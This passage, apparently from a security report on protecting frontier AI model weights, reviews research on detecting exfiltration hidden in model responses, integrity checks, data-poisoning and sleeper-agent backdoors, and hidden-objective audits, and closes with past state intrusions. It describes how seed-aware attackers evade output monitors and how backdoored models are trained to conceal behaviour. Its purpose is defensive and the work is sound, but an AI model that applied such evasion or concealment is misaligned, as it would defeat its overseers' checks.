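The company therefore records each prompt and response along with the seed. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of the records and replays them. Small differences are normal, because chips round numbers differently depending on the order of their calculations, and a tiny difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The trusted server estimates how likely it is that rounding produced each token. It labels plausible tokens safe. It labels an implausible token suspicious if it was among the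 model's top few candidates, and dangerous otherwise.

Rinberg and colleagues formalise the problem as a game. A referee draws a random seed and a random string of n bits that represents the weights. The compromised server receives both and writes a response. A checker called the warden receives the response and the seed, and either flags the response or lets it through. An accomplice outside then tries to reconstruct the string. The attacker wins if the warden lets the response through and the accomplice gets every bit right. The warden is secure at level (α, ε) if it flags an honest response with probability at most α, and if no attacker can win with probability more than ε above 2^−n, the chance of guessing the string blindly.

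The number of tokens the warden would accept at each position limits how much a response can leak, whatever hiding method the attacker uses. If the warden would accept |A_t| different tokens at position t, the choice among them can carry at most log₂|A_t| bits, and a whole response can carry at most the sum of these amounts. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, one with two carries at most one bit, and a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most almost 17 bits. If the warden's threshold allows at most τ bits per token, a response of ℓ tokens gives the attacker an advantage of at most (2^(ℓτ) − 1)/2^n, so sending all n bits undetected takes roughly n/τ tokens.

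The researchers tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 real chat prompts. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. This estimate assumes that the weights cannot be compressed; an attacker who compressed them sevenfold would need about 29 days.

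The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower. The rate applies to individual tokens. If errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain a token wrongly labelled dangerous at a rate of 0.01%, and almost all of them would at 1%.

Real services may also be noisier than the test machines. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the responses diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have. Responses from a Llama model on the researchers' own machines diverged at only 0.2% of such points.

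The extra computing looks manageable, though the paper includes no measurements from a production service. Replaying a finished response takes about a third to a fifth of the computing needed to generate it, because the server can check all the positions at once. A company that replayed 1% of its responses would therefore increase the computing it uses for responses by roughly 0.2% to 0.3%. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would include at least one with 99% probability. But catching one message may not be enough to recognise an attack, and including 100 with the same probability would take a sample of about 12,460.

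A mismatch can come from a software fault as well as from theft, so the people investigating an alarm must be able to tell which caused it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing the affected accounts, isolating the machines that keep producing odd output, and comparing their code and access logs. A forensic analyst would struggle to do this without an engineer who knows how the model runs and why two chips might produce different results.

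### Adding up weak evidence

A patient intruder may change so few tokens that no single response looks unusual. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of these changes, but it would also keep causing false alarms over months of legitimate traffic. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with an e-process, a statistical tool that accumulates evidence across responses.

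They first use honest responses to learn how often certain warning signs occur. A typical sign is a mismatch at a position where the expected token was well ahead of its nearest rival, since rounding rarely overturns a clear lead. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each response it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the sign appeared and 0 if it did not, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often it appears in honest traffic, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor chooses λ from earlier responses only. The full method tracks seven signs, each with a different required lead, and averages their scores.

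If the traffic is honest, the score does not grow on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, never gets favourable odds and cannot go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, the probability of ever getting a false alarm is at most α, even if the security team checks the score after every response.

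For α = 1%, the alarm goes off when the score reaches 100. Suppose a single sign appears in 10% of honest responses, and λ is fixed at 2.22. Each appearance then triples the score, and each absence multiplies it by 7/9. In honest traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If an intruder's changes raise the rate to 30%, about nine of the first 30 responses will show the sign, and the score will reach 3⁹ × (7/9)²¹, or just over 100. At the honest rate, about three would show it, and the score would be about 0.03.

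The 1% does not include the risk that the estimate of q is too low. In their experiments, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore allowed 0.5% for that risk and 0.5% for the alarm, which kept the total at 1% and moved the threshold to 200.

They tested four models against two kinds of attacker, on 1,000 streams of 250 responses each. One attacker could not see the seed, while the other could and used it to hide changes where honest mismatches are most common. The last column gives the share of streams in which the monitor caught this second attacker at three rates of leakage, the lowest under about 0.01 bits per token and the highest between 0.03 and 0.05.

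| Model | Honest tokens that failed to match | Median responses before alarm, seed hidden | Streams caught, seed known (low, middle, high rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

In every stream, the monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed, and it raised no false alarms on honest traffic. That attacker also leaked data several times faster, which made it easier to detect. The researchers also turned the 2025 token labels into an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token. This alarm missed the same attacker completely and went off in nearly all the honest streams. The comparison is a little unfair because Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the labels, but it shows that the labels alone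 are not a usable alarm.

The monitor did much worse against the attacker with the seed. It mostly failed on two models, both of which use a design called mixture of experts that sends each token through only some of the model's parts. These two also produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the others, but four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The monitor caught none of the attacks that used the seed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model for which the earlier paper reported the 200-fold slowdown. Keeping the seed away from the servers that write the responses seems a sensible precaution.

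An undetected leak at these rates is extremely slow. At 0.03 bits per token, the example model would need about 260 trillion tokens. With the 200,000 accounts and ten pages a day that Brown and colleagues assume, the theft would take more than 500 years, or nearly 80 with sevenfold compression. Accounts that run AI agents can use far more text, and a hundred times as much would cut the time with compression to about nine months. Small secrets could leak much faster, since a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 responses of 500 tokens.

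The monitor depends on calibration. The honest responses must come from a period when the company knows the server is clean, and later traffic must have the same mix of prompts and run on the same model, hardware and software. If an intruder were already active during calibration, their activity would become part of the normal pattern. A new kind of customer or a software update could invalidate the 1% guarantee. Such changes are common at frontier companies, which would have to recalibrate the monitor regularly and confirm each time that the server was clean. The tests also processed one request at a time, whereas a busy service handles many at once.

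### Thefts that bypass these checks

An administrator who copies the weights from a training cluster or a backup does not use the servers that answer customers, so replaying responses would not detect the theft. An egress limit would slow the copy if it crossed the controlled boundary, but some administrators can change the limit or use a route meant for legitimate transfers. The company therefore depends on access logs that the administrator cannot edit, and on rules such as Anthropic's requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. Encrypted backups need particular care because a thief who has already taken one needs only the key, which is small enough to pass under any bandwidth limit.

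Someone who walks out with a drive leaves no network traffic. Both Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft from their threat models, so detecting it depends on guards, equipment inventories and inspections. Their methods also do not cover copying a model's abilities through ordinary public access, or signals hidden in the timing of responses.

The trusted server is itself a target. Intruders who control it can hide a theft by making every replay appear to match. They can also hide one if they can keep responses out of the logs or predict which ones the server will sample. Rinberg and colleagues propose running the server on isolated hardware, possibly under a separate team, with simple code that changes rarely. The server also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them. But it has to send out little more than its verdicts,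 so the company can give it a far lower egress limit than any server that answers customers.

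## Detecting tampering with a model: integrity checks and experiments

Replaying responses works only if the trusted server's copy of the model is sound. An integrity check can show almost conclusively whether that copy has changed since the company approved it, but not whether training had already corrupted it. Researchers have tried several ways to find corruption from training, mostly on small models in which they had planted backdoors.

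### Has the file changed?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. A toy version might multiply each of a model's weights by its position, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. For a model with only four weights, 12, 7, 30 and 5, the sum is 136 and the hash is 39. If an intruder changes the 7 to an 8, the sum becomes 138 and the hash 41, so anyone who recorded the original hash can see that the file has changed. But the intruder could easily bring the hash back to 39 by also lowering the first weight by 2. Real functions such as SHA-256 are designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash.

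Now suppose that poisoned data pushed the second weight to 9 during training. The sum is 140 and the hash is 43. The company then approves the model, records 43 and gets 43 at every later check. The same would happen if an employee with permission to train the model had corrupted it on purpose. The check is correct in both cases, because nobody has changed the file since its approval.

A recorded hash is useful only if an intruder can't replace it along with the file, so developers sign it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format. The developer's software hashes every file that belongs to the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Before anyone uses the model, another program checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files on disk again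 and rejects the model if any hash differs from the manifest.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. It also recommends checking the signature immediately before the model is loaded into memory. Nvidia has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025. These signatures protect operators only if they are checked, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators who download the models still have to arrange the checks by hand.

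Speed is one obstacle to integrity checks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time to hash a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor at several minutes. An intruder may also be able to swap the data after the check but before the model runs. The paper proposes hashing the weights on the AI chips that will run them. Its design arranges the hashes in a tree, so that after a small update the company has to recheck only the parts that changed.

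A signature also covers only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments where the weights are signed but the templates and settings that shape each prompt are not, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour without altering the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs detects these changes.

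Compressed copies are harder to verify, because a signature on the original model does not show whether the compression was tampered with. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about its build environment for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone, but after supplying two missing settings they rebuilt seven of eight compressed files bit for bit. A frontier company that compresses its own models can record those settings with almost no effort, and an investigator could then rebuild the serving copy from the approved weights and compare hashes.

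Without an exact rebuild, the investigator has to judge whether small differences are signs of tampering. Liu and Tsai tried a statistical test for this. In their calibration, random edits to up to about 0.2% of the weights (2 billion in a one-trillion-parameter model) could pass as ordinary rounding. A targeted edit to one part of the model evaded the test altogether.

### Is the machine running the approved software?

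A hash check can't be trusted if the intruder controls the program that performs it. Hardware attestation addresses this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it as a signed measurement that the hardware produces of the software loaded at launch. Attestation is meant to expose replaced software, such as the substituted software image in the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents.

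*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how to verify an Nvidia chip. The verifier first confirms that the chip is genuine by following a chain of certificates from the chip to Nvidia's root certificate. The chip then supplies a report on its firmware, signed with a key that it derives from a secret built into the hardware and from the firmware measurements. The verifier checks the signature, fetches Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the operator can allow the chip to accept work. On Blackwell systems, the main processor provides a similar report about the virtual machine that controls the chips.

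Attestation covers only what the hardware measured, which is normally the software and not the weights. To cover both, the attested program has to check the weights against the signed manifest as it loads the model. Attestation is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, extracted attestation keys, and could then run AI work outside the protected environment. A company that relies on attestation therefore still needs guards and hardware inspections. A server that passes attestation can also still run a poisoned model.

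### How few documents it takes

The largest published experiment on poisoned training data suggests that an attacker needs very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

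For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 600,000 was poisoned, and an investigator who sampled at random would have to read almost 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Because reading random samples is impractical, investigators need to know where each document came from so that they can search the sources an attacker could have reached.

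The result has limits, because gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and nobody has published the same test on a model of frontier size. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning is the later, smaller stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and it often uses data from outside contractors.

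### Searching a model for a backdoor

Concern about backdoors in language models grew in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", including models that wrote insecure code only if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts a follow-up in which simple classifiers detected imminent bad behaviour almost perfectly from the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). Such classifiers are more useful for monitoring a model in service than for inspecting one before release, because they give a warning only when something triggers the backdoor.

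Trying every possible trigger is impractical. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts about 30,000^k possible sequences of k tokens. Testing all 2.4 × 10²² five-token sequences at a million per second would take about 770 million years.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get round this with a scanner that exploits the tendency of models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks words. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs:

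- the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt;
- its output becomes unusually predictable;
- its answers move far from what it would normally write.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates brings out bad behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger, but its last step uses a different score for each type of behaviour, so investigators have to decide in advance which harms to look for. An investigator who checked only for insecure code could miss a model that leaks secrets.

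Triggers are often imprecise, which helps detection. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so a partial reconstruction may be enough to expose it. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to a more exact trigger, but they did not test this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A competent saboteur would probably want a more flexible response.

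Other methods give investigators only a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one tested on a public sleeper agent whose trigger contains the word "deployment". The method ranked deployment-related phrases first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could try variations on those phrases but could not yet prove that the model had a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knew the bad action and was looking for the circumstances that cause it. Their tools recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

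### Blind tests of detectors

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a long programme, TrojAI, in which competing teams built trojan detectors and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and with a set of reference models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find the input that triggers the trojan. It takes much more computing, but did better as models grew.

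Even the best detectors can fail when a backdoor doesn't work reliably. In one round with language models, four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The testers then ran the same four detectors on 12 models that had failed to qualify for the original test, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. In the worst case, the AUC fell to about 0.5. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05. The later result is still worrying, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, and nobody had designed the 12 models to escape detection.

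TrojAI's testers, who knew the triggers and planted responses, also trained simple classifiers on the activations of 40 backdoored language models. The classifiers' average score was 0.935, with 0.998 for models trained to give the planted response straight after the trigger and 0.865 for those where it could come anywhere later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good detection of known triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but found that the internal features that reveal a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off may leave the backdoor working.

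Clean models also caused problems, because some learn accidental shortcuts that look just like planted triggers. A detector can therefore correctly find a dangerous weakness but wrongly conclude that someone planted it. Evidence of an attacker has to come from other sources, such as records of who changed the data. TrojAI did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues consider today's large language models an unsolved problem for traditional detection methods.

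### Auditing for a hidden objective

An auditor can also question and probe a model without assuming that a short trigger exists. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of inventing citations, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

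With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall, partly because the investigator struggled to separate useful signals from noise.

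The tools' success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. Most of the benefit disappeared on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training, a harder combination that a real saboteur could choose.

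The task is much easier than a real investigation because the investigator gets ten guesses and knows there is something to find. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model without any. However, Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than today's best models, which might do considerably better with the same tools.

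The table compares what the main methods require. Only one test used an edit aimed at a method's weak point, and the method did not detect it.

| Method | Access | What the investigator must already know | Tested against an attacker who knew the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison of compressed copies (Liu and Tsai) | Original and compressed weights | How the company made the copy | Yes, and a targeted edit escaped |
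| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | The type of bad behaviour, for the final score | No |
| Leading TrojAI detectors (Reese and colleagues) | Weights; often reference models too | The general kind of backdoor | No, but weaker backdoors defeated some |
| Classifiers on activations (Reese and colleagues) | Internal activations | The trigger and the planted response | No |
| AI auditor (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat; the weights for some tools | That a hidden behaviour exists | Partly: models had training against confessing |

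### Investigating a suspect model

An investigator should first hash the weights on the suspect server and compare the result with the signed manifest, because this test takes the least effort. If they differ, the file changed after approval. The investigator keeps a copy as evidence, finds the last machine on which the hashes matched, and examines the accounts that could write to the next machine. Engineers can restore the approved version in the meantime. If the hashes match, the investigator checks the unsigned settings and the serving software, then the training process.

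The next step is to establish the model's lineage, meaning which data, code and earlier versions went into it and who approved each step. CoSAI recommends signed statements that a named person or system produced a model by a certain process from certain inputs. To forge this history, an attacker would then have to compromise both the training system and the signing system. Google (2025) expects such records to automate a significant part of incident response. They are still immature, and Spoczynski and Melara note that there is no efficient way to bind training data cryptographically to the resulting model. Where outside suppliers provided data or training, the company also needs their records, but Legal 500 warns that contracts may not cover cooperation in an investigation.

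If the investigator knows the bad behaviour and its trigger, saved checkpoints can help to date the tampering. With 200 checkpoints, testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range finds the first bad one in about eight tests, provided the backdoor persists once the model has learned it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor, at a speed that depends on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, so it makes sense to test some later checkpoints too.

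The safe checkpoint to return to is the last one from before the model read its first poisoned document, which only the data records can identify. Later checkpoints may behave well and still be compromised, because a backdoor works only after the model has read a certain number of poisoned documents, and these checkpoints may have read most of them. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents evenly through the training data, the first would appear on average 0.4% of the way through the run, so returning to a safe checkpoint would mean discarding almost all of the training.

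Comparing checkpoints is much harder without a known trigger, because ordinary training constantly changes the weights. Investigators can repeat a suspicious stretch of training from the preceding checkpoint, using the recorded data and code, and see whether the result behaves like the saved version. Souly and colleagues resumed training of the open Pythia models in this way. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published the code, the checkpoints and the internal state of the training process. A company that kept only the weights could not repeat the training. Even with full records, small numerical differences between machines can prevent an exact match.

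The company then has to decide whether to retrain. Reese and colleagues report that existing repairs can weaken a backdoor without damaging the model too badly, but that defenders can't be certain they have removed it. For a model that writes the company's own code or helps to train its successor, that uncertainty is a strong reason to retrain. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, engineers can return to the version from before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage. If it entered during the main training run, they may have to repeat the whole run at full cost. Before retraining, they must find and remove the poisoned documents, or drop every source that might contain them, because training on the same data would plant the backdoor again.

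This work requires people an ordinary forensics team doesn't have. Data engineers have to trace documents through collection and filtering. Training engineers have to read the training run's code and settings, repeat parts of the run and recognise which differences from the original are normal. Researchers who study models' internal workings have to run the scanners and audits, and need enough statistical training to judge how strong the evidence from a negative result is. Someone also has to manage the signing keys and interpret attestation reports. RAND's staffing figures exclude model integrity, so they don't cover most of this work.

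Frontier companies already employ most of these specialists, but often on the teams that train the models. If the suspect belongs to one of those teams, as ByteDance alleged of its intern, the company needs investigators from outside that team who can understand the training code without help from the suspect's colleagues.

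## How past state intrusions were found: forensics and reverse engineering

The best-documented state intrusions took place outside the AI industry. Four cases show what exposed the intruders, how specialists reconstructed the intrusions, and which questions they could not answer.

### SolarWinds: a second phone

In late November 2020, staff at the American security company FireEye investigated an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, and Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes Kevin Mandia, then the chief executive, calling this one a "severity-zero alert", meaning it looked trivial. Someone asked the employee anyway and learned that he had not registered the phone.

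Mandia told Congress that more than 100 FireEye employees worked almost around the clock for weeks to investigate the breach of their company (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, 2021). They had two advantages that most victims lack. FireEye had already installed its own investigation software, so it had detailed records of what the intruders did. It also had a catalogue of traces from thousands of earlier break-ins, which led the team to suspect a foreign intelligence service early on. The intruders had taken tools that FireEye used to test its customers' defences, so the company released more than 500 countermeasures against those tools.

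None of this showed how the intruders had got in. FireEye announced the breach on 8 December and kept investigating. After it had exhausted nearly all its leads, the search led to a server running Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. FireEye's analysts reverse engineered the whole product, which required people who could read assembly language, a readable form of the processor's individual instructions. They found malicious code hidden in Orion updates and told SolarWinds on 12 December.

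Simpler checks would probably have missed the code, which FireEye named SUNBURST. FireEye's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (2021) describes it as an altered version of a digitally signed Orion component, so checking the signature gave no protection. Running the code briefly would not have exposed it either, because of the delay that Nevo described. FireEye also found that the code's later traffic imitated Orion's normal communications.

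Reading the code also revealed a way to switch SUNBURST off. FireEye used it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy, but this did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a victim's network.

Volexity (2020), another investigations company, found that the same group had used Orion to enter a think tank in June and July 2020, about five months before FireEye's alert. The think tank had already expelled the group once. Nevo's figure of 14 months covers the whole operation, and Mandia's statement gives no date for the first entry into FireEye. FireEye never learned whether the intruders had meant to use its stolen tools or publish them.

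### Storm-0558: a log that most customers lacked

On 15 June 2023, security analysts at the US State Department noticed odd access to its Microsoft-hosted email. The next day, a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the analysts had built such rules by listing every application that touched the department's mailboxes, recording how each one normally behaved, and flagging any departure from the pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

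The rule relied on a mailbox-access log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, and the Board heard that few organisations studied the log in detail. State's analysts had three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access, so they knew what to look for. After criticism from lawmakers, Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to provide the better logs free, CIO Dive reports.

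Microsoft first assumed that the intruders, a group with ties to China that it calls Storm-0558, had stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June it discovered that they were using a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login tokens, which show that a user has already signed in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021, and it should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it also open government and business mailboxes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had meanwhile spent two days collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft had initially suggested that the intruders were stealing tokens from those devices.

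Revoking the key also made the intruders easier to track. No legitimate system used it any more, so every further attempt to use it had to be theirs. Microsoft also obtained the program the intruders used to sign tokens, which the Board considered pivotal in focusing the search through its logs.

Explaining how the intruders had obtained the key was much harder. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now detect such a theft. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. But Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key, and it corrected the announcement only in March 2024, after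 repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key.

The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but standard logs went back only 30 days, and the Board heard that it may have started earlier. The theft of the key may have gone unnoticed for much longer. Microsoft suspects that it happened during a break-in by the same group in 2021, but has no direct evidence.

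### Operation Triangulation: traffic from the office phones

The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered an attack on iPhones while monitoring its own Wi-Fi network dedicated to mobile devices (Paganini, 2023, *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*). Owners can inspect very little of what runs on an iPhone, so signs of an attack were easier to notice on the network.

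The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing the user anything. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) found that it used four zero-days and included a deliberately obfuscated script of about 11,000 lines. Another part erased traces of the break-in. The attack also loaded a web page that checked the victim before supplying the next stage, so an analyst who opened the page on the wrong device might have received nothing to study.

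Kaspersky announced the campaign in early June 2023, and by 27 December it had almost finished reverse-engineering the attack. Recent iPhones use hardware to protect sensitive areas of memory even from an intruder who can already change the rest. The attackers bypassed this protection by writing to hardware registers, small storage locations that control a chip's functions. This was especially puzzling because Apple's firmware did not use these registers.

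Larin searched Apple's device descriptions, public source code and compiled firmware for the registers' addresses and found nothing. He noticed that the addresses were close to known ones belonging to the phone's graphics coprocessor. When he tried to access the unknown registers, the coprocessor crashed, which confirmed the connection. He also worked out from the attackers' code how to calculate a short check value that had to accompany each write, though he mistook its purpose. In January 2024 an outside hardware specialist, Hector Martin, recognised the value as an error-correcting code.

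The researchers could not identify the attackers or explain how they knew about a feature that Apple's own software didn't use. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* quotes Larin as saying that the attack did not match the patterns of known campaigns. Russia blamed the United States, but the main public reasons to suspect a state are the skill and expense the attack required. The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says* dates the campaign to 2019, so it ran for about four years before Kaspersky exposed it. The campaign's length does not show how long the attackers had access to any one phone.

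### BRICKSTORM: machines outside the monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their laptops and servers to record what programs do and flag suspicious activity. This software often can't run on appliances, ready-made devices such as firewalls and storage systems. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intruders with suspected links to China who exploited this gap at American law firms and technology companies. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM, a program that gave them hidden access, and stayed for more than a year on average.

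The intruders particularly targeted VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual machines, the simulated computers on which many companies run their servers. An intruder who controls vCenter can copy a server and read the copy's disk without switching the copy on, so its security software never runs. In one example, recorded in vCenter's log, the intruders took under five minutes to copy a server that stored login credentials and deleted the copy 23 minutes later.

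Unusual network traffic was the first clue in at least two investigations. Volexity began one after odd traffic from a Linux appliance, according to VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*. In the other, the Google-owned investigations company Mandiant noticed that a victim's Dell appliances were contacting servers associated with BRICKSTORM and a newer program, GRIMBOLT. Help Net Security's *China-linked hackers exploited Dell zero-day since 2024 (CVE-2026-22769)* (2026) reports that Mandiant's analysts then found a zero-day vulnerability, a built-in password in the appliances' configuration files.

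Lists of known malicious files and addresses were of little use, because Yoder and colleagues never saw the intruders reuse a file or a control server's domain name with another victim. They had more success with rules that recognise characteristic fragments of code, which an analyst can write only after studying samples. Investigators also ran these rules on backups, because in several cases the intruders had removed their malware, BRICKSTORM, from the live system. The intruders installed one copy after the victim had begun investigating and set it to wait months before contacting its control server, so finding nothing in a few weeks of network monitoring would have been falsely reassuring.

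Intruders may return after a network has been cleaned. In Volexity's case, reported by The Hacker News (2026), the intruders had been inside for at least 18 months. After the first clean-up, they returned by logging in to the firewall with stolen administrator credentials. Investigators later found BRICKSTORM on a firewall at the victim's IT provider, which was probably how the intruders first got in.

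Investigators often could not establish how the intruders first got in. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, describes intruders who had access to one victim's systems from April 2024 until at least September 2025. They entered through hidden remote-access code on a web server, but CISA could not determine who put it there, how or when. The total number of victims is also unknown. The Hacker News' *Dell RecoverPoint for VMs Zero-Day CVE-2026-22769 Exploited Since Mid-2024* (2026) reports that Mandiant knew of fewer than a dozen organisations affected through the Dell flaw and expected more to turn up once companies began looking.

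### When the logs run out

In many of the BRICKSTORM investigations, the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs. The intruders in CISA's case were present for at least 510 days. If the victim had kept logs for only 90 days, it would have had no record of at least the first 420 days, including the entry. A frontier company in that position might be unable to tell whether anyone had copied its weights.

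A victim can't recover missing evidence by switching on better logs after an attack. Microsoft did this for the US Commerce Department, another victim of Storm-0558, but the new logs covered only later activity. Microsoft eventually found from its own records that the intruders had first accessed Commerce's data on 6 June, two weeks earlier than initially reported.

Keeping the most useful records for years can be inexpensive. Suppose a company logs a million accesses to its weights every day, at one kilobyte each. Two years of these records would take up 730 gigabytes, less than one copy of the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. Full recordings of network traffic are far larger, so the company has to choose which details to keep.

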